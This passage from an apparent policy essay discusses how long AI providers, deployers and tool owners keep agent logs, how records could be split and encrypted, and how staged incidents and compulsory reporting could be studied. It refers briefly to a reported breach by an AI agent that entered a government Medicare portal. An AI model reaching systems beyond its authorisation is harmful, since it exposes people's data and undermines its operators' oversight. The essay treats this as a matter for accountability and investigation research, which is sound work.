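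Model providers also delete data on their own schedules. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered to store nothing for approved customers unless the law required it. That protects confidential material but leaves no provider's copy for an investigator who needs one.

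Thirty days is short compared with the time people take to ask what an agent did. If a customer's agent had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, a copy kept for 30 days would have been gone by 18 July, over three weeks before OpenAI documented its own agent's breach. Someone refused a loan in the United States may have 60 days just to request the reasons.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation begins. Developers could keep logs for longer from the start if an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. This is a sensible compromise for incidents that somebody notices in time, but an extension triggered by a complaint doesn't help an organisation that is unaware of the problem.

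A company can also keep different parts of a record for different periods. It might keep the time, tool, amount, rule and approver of each payment for years, and delete the customer's messages after a few months. If it stores the messages separately in encrypted form, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, it can destroy the messages' keys without breaking the hash chain. Someone still has to decide in advance which fields an investigator will need.

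### Who should hold the record, and who should open it

Companies could stage incidents to find out which copies of the record are worth keeping. They would plant a known fault in a test version of a support or payment system, let an agent run, and have the model provider, deployer and tool owner each apply their normal deletion schedule. After one, three and nine months, investigators who didn't know the fault would receive the surviving records one holder at a time. Researchers would note which questions each addition let the investigators answer correctly.

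If the provider's copy rarely changed the answers about what happened and who approved it, deployers and tool owners could hold the main record, and providers could delete theirs early. If investigators often needed the model's full reasoning to find the planted fault, that would support requiring providers to keep it for high-stakes work.

The effect of access on an investigation should be tested separately. Two teams could investigate the same incident, one with transcripts the company selected and the other allowed to search the company's systems under confidentiality rules. A third party would read both reports before and after redaction. The PHASEONE misunderstanding suggests that a wider selection can change the findings, but it is only one example, and the later visits also gave the investigators more time.

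People who want companies to keep control over access can argue that records contain customers' secrets, and that a company that fears compulsory inspection may look less hard for its own mistakes. The opposing argument is that Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI decided to tell it, and OpenAI chose when and how to do so.

Australia may provide some evidence on the effects of compulsory reporting. Its government is considering requiring reports of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. If Australia adopts the requirement, researchers could compare how long companies take to notify affected organisations before and after the change, and how many incidents those organisations discover first. Faster notices would support making reporting compulsory. If companies also voluntarily reported far fewer incidents while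 outsiders kept finding new ones, there would be more reason to fear that compulsory reporting makes companies stop looking.
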